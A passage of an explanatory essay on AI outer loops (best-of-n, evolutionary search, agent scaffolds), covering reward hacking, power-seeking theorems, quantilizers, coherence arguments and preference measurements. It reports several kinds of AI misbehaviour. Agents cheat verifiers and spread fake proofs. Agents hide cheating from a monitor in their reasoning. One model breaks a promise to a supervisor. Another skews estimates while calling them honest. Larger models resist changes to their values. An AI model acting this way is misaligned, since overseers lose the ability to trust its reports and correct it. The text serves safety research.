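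Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but similar cheating has also arisen without a planted example. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (2026), by Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. Cheating began when they reached the harder open ones. According to tbreak, one agent found a flaw in a simple proof checker, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Some agents checked the fakes, warned the others and filed complaints.

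### Four checks

How often a model produces an exploit and whether it aims at the flaw are separate questions. A model could write out a full plan to cheat once in 1,000 attempts, or fall into the same flaw constantly without aiming at it:

| | The model aimed at the flaw | The model did not aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| **Common without selection** | Agents that had seen an accepted cheat | Database programs whose parts fail when combined |
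| **Rare without selection** | One sample in 1,000 with a written plan to cheat | A function that happens to dip below zero between the points checked |

The following checks help place an exploit in the table:

1. *Count exploits in unselected samples.* Use the exact prompt that led to the exploit, including any archive or team record, and then the prompt from the start of the run. If exploits are common only with the later prompt, earlier rounds probably put the idea there. Passing the visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to count as cheating, because honest code can have bugs, so someone has to read the outputs.
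2. *Vary n.* If exploits are rare accidents or rare plans, the loop should return few of them at small n and many more as n grows. If the model cheats habitually, the rate is already high at n = 1.
3. *Read the model's reasoning and code comments.* A stated plan, as in the guard puzzle, is strong evidence of aiming. The lack of one is much weaker evidence, since models can leave out what decided their answer. Vaid describes earlier work in which agents trained under a monitor kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Hiding the checking code from the model is a useful extra test, because the rate of accidents should stay the same.
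4. *Repair the verifier.* Begin by scoring the stored candidates again. With the hidden tests, the SpecBench run would have preferred the genuine compiler to the table. Then draw new single outputs with the model aware of the new verifier. A large loop may find another flaw whether or not the model is looking for one, so a new exploit in the loop's output proves little. If single outputs now often exploit a different flaw, the model is probably aiming at whatever flaws it can find.

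The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests can be hard to close. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

The remedy depends on where the exploit came from. If the loop selected a rare exploit, a better verifier, fewer samples or a gentler selection rule may be enough. If the exploit came from the record, the system should mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, as Vaid suggests. A model that looks for flaws in single runs will keep doing so without the loop, so its developers would have to change the model.

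## Whether power-seeking arguments apply to an outer loop

An exploit like the compiler's table of answers does limited harm, because the program can only print answers. Many people in AI safety worry more that a system good enough at reaching its goals will gather money, computing power and influence, and resist shutdown, because these steps help with almost any goal. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee, make paperclips or cure a disease if someone has switched it off. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Researchers call it *instrumental convergence*, because many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

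Power-seeking arguments usually concern an agent with goals of its own. A best-of-n loop is only a few lines of code, but it pushes a system towards outcomes that rank high on some scale. If that is enough for the arguments to apply, a loop could make a system seek power even when the model inside it has no such tendency.

### Choices that someone can redirect

In 2021, Alex Turner and others proved a formal version of the argument. They measured the *power* of a situation by how well the best possible policy would do from there, averaged over many reward functions. Under certain symmetry conditions, most reward functions make it optimal to move towards situations with more options and away from dead ends such as shutdown. Real systems are rarely optimal, so it was unclear how far the result applied to them.

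Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that optimality isn't necessary. It is enough for the decision process to be *retargetable*, meaning that changing one parameter, such as the utility of each outcome, can redirect its choice. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, let θ be the parameter, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the process ends in A when the parameter is θ. Let φ be a fixed way of swapping the values in θ among the outcomes. The process is retargetable from A to B if some φ exists such that, for every θ,

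if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ).

Every setting that favors A then has a reordered version that favors B. Swapping never turns two different settings into the same one, so at least as many reorderings favor B as favor A. If there are n such swaps and no two of them ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many reorderings favor B as favor A.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified game of Pac-Man. Pac-Man can turn left and die to a ghost, or turn right and reach either an apple or a cherry. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A player that always picks the highest utility chooses death if death is worth 10, but swapping death's utility with that of the apple or the cherry makes it choose that fruit instead. The player chooses death in two of the six possible orderings and stays alive in the other four.

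The theorem doesn't require the player to maximize utility. A player that always picks the lowest utility also survives in four of the six orderings. The same is true of one that picks outcomes with probability proportional to exp(utility/T), the formula FunSearch uses to choose parent programs. A *satisficer*, which picks at random among outcomes above some threshold, also fits the theorem, but more weakly. With a threshold of 3, two orderings favor survival and the other four are ties, which the theorem doesn't count. Turner and Tadepalli give a "stubborn" player, which chooses death whatever the utilities are, as an example of a process that is not retargetable.

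### Best-of-n as a retargetable process

Their list also includes drawing k outcomes uniformly at random and taking the best, which is the simplest form of outer loop. Suppose the loop draws two different outcomes out of the three and keeps the one with the higher utility. The three possible pairs are equally likely. If death has the highest utility, the loop returns it from the two pairs that contain it, so Pac-Man survives a third of the time. If death ranks in the middle, the loop returns it only when it is paired with the lowest outcome, so Pac-Man survives two thirds of the time. If death ranks last, the loop never returns it.

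| Rank of death | Orderings | Survival, random pick | Survival, best of 2 | Survival, always the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Middle | 2 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Lowest | 2 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| **Average** | | **67%** | **67%** | **67%** |

The loop therefore favors survival in four of the six orderings. Turner and Tadepalli's version allows the same outcome to come up twice, which changes the percentages but not this count.

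The averages are the same in every column because reordering the utilities treats all three outcomes alike, so each gets a third of the probability. Survival is common because two of the three outcomes require it, not because the loop optimizes hard. More samples only make the result depend more on the particular utilities.

"Most orderings favor B" also doesn't imply a preference for B. Suppose three options score (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) under three settings of the parameter. The first option beats the second in two of the three settings, the second beats the third in two, and the third beats the first in two. A system could have all three tendencies without ranking the options consistently.

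### Picking an outcome and picking an action

The theorem assumes that the process can bring about whichever outcome it chooses. Turner and Tadepalli point out in a footnote that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. A player who presses random keys in the real Pac-Man soon dies, although most of the game's possible endings require getting past the first ghost.

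In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions and has to get past deadly traps to leave the first room. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, so a process that picks a final screen and can reach it will nearly always leave. But if leaving takes ten particular moves in a row, a random sequence gets them right only once in 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, attempts. A loop that draws 1,000 random sequences and keeps the best would then find the way out about 0.01% of the time, whatever its scoring function rewards.

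Turner and Tadepalli make the same point about learning algorithms. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so changing its reward could not redirect it to anything outside. Go-Explore can be redirected to outcomes outside the room. It stores the places it has reached, much like an evolutionary archive, and returns to them before exploring further. In the invented case of ten moves, a loop that scored progress towards the exit and kept each correct move would need about 50 draws. Rounds of selection can therefore make a system retargetable over distant outcomes even when the process that proposes its moves is not.

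Language models complicate this, because they don't behave at random. A model trained only to imitate human text has no utility function to change. It produces what people tend to write, and people rarely write plans to take over a power grid. In that respect it resembles the stubborn player. But anyone can redirect the same model with a prompt, and an outer loop adds a scoring function that a programmer can replace in minutes. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve switched between mathematical problems this way, without any change to the model's weights. A loop can therefore make a system much more retargetable than its model is.

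How far the loop can redirect the system depends on the base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli's results for best-of-k assume that the loop draws every outcome with equal probability. Suppose instead that a clumsy model steers Pac-Man into the ghost in 98% of games and reaches the apple and the cherry in 1% each:

| Rank of death | Survival, best of 2 | Survival, best of 50 | Survival, best of 200 |
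|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.04% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Middle | 2% | 39% | 87% |
| Lowest | 4% | 64% | 98% |
| **Orderings that favor survival** | **0 of 6** | **2 of 6** | **4 of 6** |

With two samples, the loop behaves much as the model does, and Pac-Man dies under every ordering. The tendency to survive appears only once the loop draws enough samples to find the rare fruit reliably. Likewise, if the model almost never reaches outcomes that require power, a loop that draws a modest number of samples won't find them. This protection lasts only while the model keeps behaving this way, and training it on the outputs the loop selects changes its behavior.

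### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a design that relies on this protection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work there, illustrates the problem with the example of an AI told to win money on the stock market. An AI that only maximizes its winnings would disregard whether it causes a crash.

A *quantilizer* takes a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, ranks the actions by utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, or 100 times as likely when q = 1%. If 1 in 100,000 of the base actions would crash the market, each action a 1% quantilizer takes has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash, even if crashes score extremely well.

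Best-of-100 has the same cap as a 1% quantilizer, but the quantilizer's picks score higher on average. On average, 0.5% of the base distribution scores higher than the quantilizer's pick, compared with 1% for best-of-100. The gentler rule from the discussion of exploits, which returns a random one of the top ten out of 1,000 samples, is approximately a 1% quantilizer.

Turner and Tadepalli's list of retargetable processes includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. The safety of gentle selection therefore depends entirely on the base distribution. If a model already cheats in most of its outputs, as agents did after seeing a cheat accepted, a cap on how much selection can increase cheating gives no protection.

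The cap also weakens with repeated use. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per action becomes a 63% chance of at least one crash over 1,000 actions. If someone repeatedly trains the model on the quantilizer's outputs, the caps multiply, so three rounds with q = 1% could make an action a million times as likely as it was under the original model.

A base distribution that is safe on average is also not enough, because people will usually want the system to achieve something. Suppose 99.9% of a model's plans achieve nothing, and one in ten of the rest is harmful. Only 1 plan in 10,000 is harmful overall, but if people choose q = 0.1% to get a plan that works, a tenth of the selected plans will be harmful.

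### An optimizer around a model that wants nothing

The theorems count outcomes but don't explain how a loop would come to pursue them. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by a writer using the name Veedrac, tells a story in which this happens. A developer has built a very capable text predictor with no memory between calls, no wish to improve itself and no plans longer than one pass through the network. The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short program that asks the model for a list of ideas, asks it for code for each idea, and runs all of the code.

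The developer doesn't run the program, and Veedrac imagines what could have followed if they had. The program might have crashed or placed a lot of orders. But some of the generated programs might have called the model again, added error handling and started further programs. One branch might eventually have recorded its results in a database, become better coordinated than the others and shut them down. Veedrac writes of the system that "it is not evolving inside the model, it is evolving around the model". The model wrote the first program because it was a good answer to the question, which didn't require its weights to encode a goal of getting paperclips.

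The story separates having a target from selecting among ways to reach it, two things that people often confuse. The first program is a scaffold that runs every idea without comparing them, so it does no selection. Selection begins when one branch starts recording results and stopping its rivals. The target is present from the start, because every prompt includes the aim of getting the most paperclips. A system can therefore pursue a goal that is written in its prompts but not represented in the model between calls.

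The story is much weaker as evidence. It requires the model to write programs that keep running after their own errors, discover the machines they are running on and detect that they need coordinating. Each step is plausible for a strong enough model, but Veedrac gives no reason to expect the whole sequence and acknowledges several ways the program could fail.

Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from *optimality*, the quality of what the model can produce, and that an agent is only a way of using it. The agent part could be a few badly written scripts that keep calling the model. One reader summarized this as the claim that agency is independent of optimization power. Another objected that this is clearly false under any reasonable definition of those terms. He thought it misleading to imagine a system that plans every step first and involves agency only when carrying out the plan, because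 carrying out a plan takes thought along the way. He also complained that the essay phrased a story built around an intuition as an argument.

Veedrac replied that the story doesn't work that way, because the model produces each step on demand, given what has happened so far. Being able to think of a good next step is still different from being the system that takes it. In other comments, Veedrac added that a dog is an agent but isn't dangerous, and that something highly optimized can be dangerous without being an agent.

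Both views seem partly right. The model and the scaffold are separable in the sense that the scaffold can supply persistence and access to the world while the model does the thinking at every step, and an engineer can replace either one without changing the other. But a long task needs both, so testing the model on single questions and reading the scaffold's code would not reveal what the combination can do. Only experiments on the combinations would, as with the strong model and the search loop in the earlier ablations.

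Another commenter thought most highly optimized outputs are harmless. For example, measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might take dangerous equipment, but the result is a number on paper. Veedrac answered that such a measurement is safe because its domain is so narrow. This matters for outer loops because people usually choose the domain when they decide what counts as a candidate.

### What the critics dispute

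Philosophers have attacked the general argument in several places, and their objections apply unequally to models, loops and whole systems.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers a perfectly rational agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that Sia is more likely than chance to make choices that leave less to luck, preserve her desires and give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, resources or self-improvement. He explains this partly by distinguishing between having something useful and pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow reach his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk quickly has no reason to acquire technology first.

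Gallow's objection concerns whole agents that weigh costs against benefits. A reader replied that the decision problems in his article contain nothing like acquiring resources, so they can't show that agents wouldn't do so. For an outer loop, the assumption of random desires matters more. People write the scoring function and can read it, so they don't have to guess at the target by imagining a random draw. But they don't know which unwanted outputs will also score well.

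Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the power-seeking argument. He models decisions as branching trees, assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, and shows that power is useful for most possible goals. But he also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power unless we know something about its goals, so knowing that power is useful often won't predict what the agent does. The prediction becomes more reliable when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, but a best-of-n loop over written answers never has an option close to that. He notes that a language model isn't very agentic alone but can be part of a system that is, so his argument applies to the whole system.

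Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people move between three claims of very different strength:

- Power would help with many goals.
- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. He thinks the theorems don't support anything as strong as the third claim.

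One of his objections is that a theorem about reorderings of an agent's utilities tells us little about how a particular agent will behave, because the agent acts on the utilities it actually has. This objection works well for a trained model but is somewhat weaker for an outer loop, because people do give the same loop one scoring function after another. Even so, they don't choose those functions by randomly shuffling the values of all possible outcomes.

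Another objection is to the way the theorems count states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either telling agents about Dreamland would easily remove the threat, or sophisticated agents would see little difference between its states, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The Pac-Man example has the same weakness. If we count being caught by each of three ghosts as a separate outcome, three of the five outcomes are deaths, and a player that always picks the best outcome now dies in 60% of the orderings.

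Thorstad's evidence about current models is less relevant to loops. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. That is modest evidence about what the model usually does. But if it proposed such a plan once in 10,000 attempts, a loop that drew 10,000 plans and scored them only on speed would draw at least one about 63% of the time, and would return it if it was the fastest. The model's moral understanding protects the system only if moral considerations also affect the verifier's scores.

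Two further papers deal with gaps in the argument that are easier to fill for a loop than for an agent. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the argument's defenders need to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. For a loop, it can simply mean raising the expected score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". In a loop, somebody can measure the magnitude by comparing the scores of candidates that gain extra resources with those of candidates that don't.

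### What a loop needs before the argument has force

The power-seeking argument applies only weakly to an outer loop unless four conditions hold. The candidates have to act in the world, because a loop that compares mathematical objects has no candidates that could gain money or prevent shutdown. They need a long enough horizon for resources gained early to be useful later. The verifier has to reward the outcome regardless of how the candidate reached it. And the model has to propose candidates that gain power often enough for the loop to find them.

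In an invented example that meets all the conditions, a firm runs several hundred trading agents and replaces them every month with copies in proportion to their profits. One agent in 100 has a habit of keeping access to accounts and data it no longer needs, and the extra access raises its profits by 50%. The odds that a randomly chosen agent has the habit grow by half each month, so after 12 months 57% of the agents would have it. No agent needs to plan to gain power, and the loop contains no description of access. The habit could spread even among agents that would never choose to keep the access if asked, much as Krueger and colleagues' population-based training produced cooperation that no agent had calculated.

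Most of the loops that researchers have studied are far from this case:

| Loop | Do candidates act in the world? | Time for gains to build up | What the verifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n on written answers | No | None | The text |
| LinCodeEvolve | No, they construct codes | One program run | Properties of the code |
| AIDE writing a compiler | Only on the project's files | One run of the search | Visible tests |
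| Invented trading agents | Yes | Months | Profit |

Even a mathematical search can contain a small version of the problem. Programs that run a numerical search usually score better with more computing time, so a program that got around its time limit would have an advantage. The extra time would last only for one run unless the program also found a way to keep it, but a developer who sees such a program should treat it as more serious than an ordinary flaw in the scoring, because the exploit gains a resource.

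People can also supply the action that an outer loop lacks. Suppose a company asks a model for 10,000 business plans, scores them by predicted profit and carries out the winner. The loop only handles text, but choosing a plan and having people carry it out is close to driving to a chosen destination, which is the case the theorem covers. Plans that depend on controlling suppliers or avoiding oversight may well score highly, and a scoring function that counts only profit would not filter them out.

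## Whether coherence arguments and goal attributions fit the model, the loop or the whole

Power-seeking arguments are strongest for a system that ranks all outcomes consistently and works towards the ones it ranks highest. *Coherence arguments* are meant to show that capable systems will end up like this. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for each swap to a fruit they prefer. A trader can offer them three swaps in turn, after which they hold the fruit they started with and are three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

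According to the argument, a system that avoids such losses must choose as if it were maximizing expected utility, meaning as if it gave every outcome a number and picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average. On this view, competition and training weed out systems that waste resources, so powerful AI systems should become expected-utility maximizers.

### What has to bear the loss

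The last step assumes that whatever suffers the loss also changes because of it. In an AI system these can be different things. Suppose a company uses a language model to buy supplies, and a seller finds a money pump. The company loses money, but the model's weights don't change. The company could retrain the model, but it would be cheaper to add a line to the scaffold that stops the system from buying back what it has just sold. The whole system is then harder to exploit, but the model's choices are no more consistent than before.

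Losses can shape the weights only if they feed into training. In Economy of Minds, the market of prompts, bankruptcy removed individual prompts but left their shared model unchanged.

An outer loop can be consistent without any pressure to be. If its verifier gives every output a number, its comparisons can't form a cycle. They can if the loop compares each new output with the current best by a majority vote of judges. As with the three parameter settings in the discussion of power-seeking, each judge can be consistent while different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The loop then returns whichever of the three arrives last.

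### A market without a utility function

Financial markets are a useful test case because extracting free money from them is hard. The researcher John Wentworth argued that a market of utility maximizers can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function of its own.

Suppose a market has two traders, Alice, who values an apple as much as two pears, and Bob, who values a pear as much as two apples. Someone offers the market three pears for two apples. If Alice owns all the fruit, she refuses, because her two apples are worth four pears to her. If Bob owns it all, he accepts, because his two apples are worth only one pear to him. The market holds the same fruit in both cases, so no utility function over its total holdings predicts both answers. An outsider still can't use a series of trades to return both traders to their original individual holdings, because they accept an exchange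 only if somebody gains and nobody loses.

Listing who owns what describes the market more completely, but it doesn't produce a utility function either. Alice vetoes any trade that takes fruit from her and gives it to Bob, and Bob vetoes the reverse, so the market prefers neither division of the fruit. It isn't indifferent between them, because an indifferent chooser would switch for a small bonus, and Alice would still refuse to give up her fruit if she and Bob each got an extra cent. Economists and philosophers call such preferences *incomplete*.

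Outer loops can have incomplete preferences too. Some archives, such as AlphaEvolve's, can keep the best program of each type. If the types are short and long programs, the archive replaces a short program only with a better short one and never ranks it against a long one.

Wentworth argued that any system with consistent but incomplete preferences behaves like a committee of utility maximizers, each with a veto.

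### What a veto costs

Wentworth later changed his mind, after Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him that such a committee passes up gains it could have had. *Why Not Subagents?* sets out the new argument with two people, John and David, who share a pizza and must agree before swapping it for another. Their utilities for the three toppings that matter here are:

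| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they accept a swap from mushroom to pepperoni. John vetoes any swap to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap away from it. Their lack of a joint preference about anchovy can't be treated as equal utility, because anchovy would then have to equal both mushroom and pepperoni, and they prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

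In a simplified version, the pair starts with each topping equally often and receives one offer of a random different topping. They could sign a contract beforehand in which John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni:

| | Ends with mushroom | Ends with pepperoni | Ends with anchovy | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
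| Both keep their vetoes | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| With the contract | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The contract replaces mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones and leaves the share of anchovy unchanged, so both people gain. It also makes the pair act as if it ranked all three toppings, with pepperoni first and mushroom last.

The contract doesn't always help David. If the pair starts with anchovy half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, his average is 2.375 with or without the contract, so he has no reason to sign. *Why Not Subagents?* solves this by randomizing. If a coin toss decides whether David gives up his veto, the share of anchovy again stays the same, but David's average rises to 2.5 and John's rises from 1.875 to 2.

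The essay concludes that members of a committee will keep signing such contracts until the committee behaves like a single utility maximizer. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that John and David think ahead when they sign but not when they trade, and that they may disagree about which offers are likely. The essay suggests that a designer, evolution or training could supply the foresight by shaping the preferences in advance.

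That suggestion makes the conclusion depend on who can change which part of a system. Training could complete a model's preferences, and an engineer could complete a loop's by giving its archive a single score. Traders can complete a market's preferences only if they can find one another and enforce a contract. *Why Not Subagents?* notes that most economists deny that real markets act like a single agent, and jokes that somebody could get rich by arranging the missing contracts. Many of those gains seem to remain uncollected, which suggests that preferences can stay incomplete for a long time.

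### Avoiding losses with incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliot Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown, so he has a reason to want such preferences to be stable. He objects that the theorems usually cited for the coherence argument don't establish its conclusion. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that someone's choices fit expected-utility maximization if and only if their preferences satisfy four conditions, one of which is completeness. The theorem doesn't show that a system with incomplete preferences will suffer losses, so that claim needs a separate argument.

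The philosopher Johan Gustafsson made such an argument in 2022. Suppose a traveler has a ticket to Rome and $100, and can't rank Rome against Tokyo, with or without the money. They might swap both for a ticket to Tokyo, then swap that for a ticket to Rome, losing $100. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) summarizes Thornley's reply that the traveler can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up Rome with $100, they would refuse Rome without it. Petersen later developed this idea into a formal rule that protects against money pumps.

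Thornley's rule prevents a sure loss, while the contract argument concerns gains missed on average, so the two sides partly address different questions. John and David never trade down by their shared standards, yet they are worse off without the contract than with it. A system that only has to avoid exploitation can probably keep incomplete preferences, but one competing with rivals that take every available gain may be unable to.

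Thornley's rule also requires a record of refused options. A model that sees only the current offer can't follow it, but a scaffold that logs earlier offers can enforce it. Whether someone can exploit the system may therefore depend on a few lines of code outside the model.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that coherence alone is not informative, because any sequence of actions maximizes a utility function that gives that exact sequence the highest value. In the same way, a bottle cap can be described as aiming to behave like a bottle cap. Predicting power-seeking also requires knowing what the utility function covers and how simple it is.

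### Preferences measured in the model alone

Researchers can also measure directly whether a model's choices are consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They reversed the order of each pair and repeated the questions. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that

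P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. If two outcomes' averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the quarter expected if the models chose at random. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Simple probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, so the ranking isn't only a pattern that appears after averaging thousands of answers.

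Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more opposed to changes in their own values, but also to outcomes that gave AI coercive power.

Other researchers question how much the format of the questions affected the results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed models' survey answers by more than the typical difference between countries. It also reexamined the comparisons of lives and found that scales with and without a neutral option can produce very different results. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer that two actions are equal or that it depends, and reported how often they gave those answers.

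This criticism matters especially for completeness. A model that must answer A or B can't express an incomplete preference, so decisive answers are weak evidence that its preferences are complete. A better test would add a small bonus, such as comparing 100 lives in one country with 100 in another, and then 101 with 100. A model that was indifferent between the first two options should choose the larger number almost every time. If its preferences are incomplete, the extra life might make no difference, although noisy answers could produce the same pattern.

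Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave choices consequences by requiring 20 models to do the tasks they picked. Consistency again rose with capability. The models avoided long, tedious tasks and questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. Questions with unwelcome answers rated 310 Elo points lower, so, other things being equal, a model picked the other question about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found broadly stable preferences when models chose between investments with different risks and returns.

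### Whether those preferences guide the model's work

A model's consistent ranking of outcomes need not motivate it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would supposedly fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low.

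Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could write better, since a direct appeal for effort produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time. They also wrote worse than usual when the promised outcome was harmful. So the ranking was real, but the models did not work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly.

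*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in strategic games. Preferences fitted to direct questions didn't reliably predict the final round, and the mismatch was most consistent for the money the model earned for itself.

There is also evidence that models' values affect what they produce. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet in which an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that would fund the cause. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million spots and revised down to 36 million, just below the 40 million threshold, while describing each estimate as honest.

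The two results may be compatible, since a model's values can sway a rough estimate, while an essay competition requires extra effort for a distant reward. But Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient. That is closer to the motivation Zhou and Ackerman failed to find. Repeating Zhou and Ackerman's test in tasks where the model acts directly would help settle whether models have this motivation.

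### Goals written in the scaffold

A *language agent* is a scaffold that repeatedly calls a language model and stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as sentences. In the simulated town of Smallville, for example, one resident had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading his neighbors to vote for him. The scaffold fed his goals and memories back to the model, which planned each step.

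Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that such systems are easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning. People can write the goal in plain English instead of encoding it in a reward function, and they can read the plans and stop a dangerous one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini began with Joseph Carlsmith's estimates, which imply a risk of about 10% that people lose control catastrophically if AI with general human abilities arrives:

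| Assumption | Safe systems are much harder to build | Some seek power | They disempower humanity | That is a catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | about 10% |
| Language agents help a lot | 4% | 32.5% | 4% | 95% | 0.05% |
| Language agents help modestly | 20% | 49% | 20% | 95% | 1.9% |

They present these as illustrations of their argument and not as precise forecasts.

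They also considered whether the model inside the agent might have goals of its own. They thought it would be hard for the model to pursue such goals secretly, because nobody tells it that its outputs control an agent, its weights don't change during use, and it would have to write any long-term plan into the readable memory.

That reply is much weaker now. Developers routinely use reinforcement learning to train models as agents, with tools, files and test results, so the model can often recognize the kind of scaffold around it. This training can also add dispositions that appear nowhere in the stored text. OpenAI's o3 learned to act on its beliefs about a grader, even when that meant breaking a promise to a supervisor.

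The model also has to interpret the goal. An instruction to grade answers fairly doesn't specify what fairness requires in each case, so the model's own tendencies shape how it grades. Betley and colleagues had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex grade answers that all came from one model but were labeled with different models' names. Both agents gave higher scores to answers attributed to more capable models. Claude Code also favored answers labeled as Claude's over those labeled as GPT-4o's, and Codex did the reverse on one of two data sets. Adding an instruction to be fair removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

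Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discounted an earlier finding that models' reasoning can hide a bias, partly because they couldn't reproduce it with GPT-4. Betley and colleagues found hidden bias in all the frontier models they tested, though it was often small. This weakens the claim that people can detect a bad aim by reading a language agent's plans. If language agents made detection ten times as effective but were no easier to align, the same calculation would give a risk of about 1%. If the relevant aims didn't show in the text either, the risk would return to about 10%.

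Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are still right that much of the goal is in the scaffold. If someone deletes the election from the Smallville resident's file, he will probably stop campaigning, and a different model given the original file would probably campaign too. The scaffold is often the best place to look for what an agent will try to do, but reading it isn't enough to rule out other influences.

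### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. To find out how strongly it aims for the cheese:

1. Describe a range of cheese-seeking mice, from one that moves at random to one that always goes the right way, making no other assumptions about them.
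2. Find the one that best predicts the real mouse's moves.
3. Measure how much better that prediction is than a random guess, using the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each move.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

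By the same measure, a loop can add goal-directedness. Suppose the mouse moves at random, so it scores 0. An outer loop draws three moves from it, checks which ones lead to the cheese, and carries out one that does, if any do. The combined system gets the cheese 87.5% of the time and scores 0.32. With ten draws it scores 0.69, almost the maximum, although the mouse's own behavior hasn't changed.

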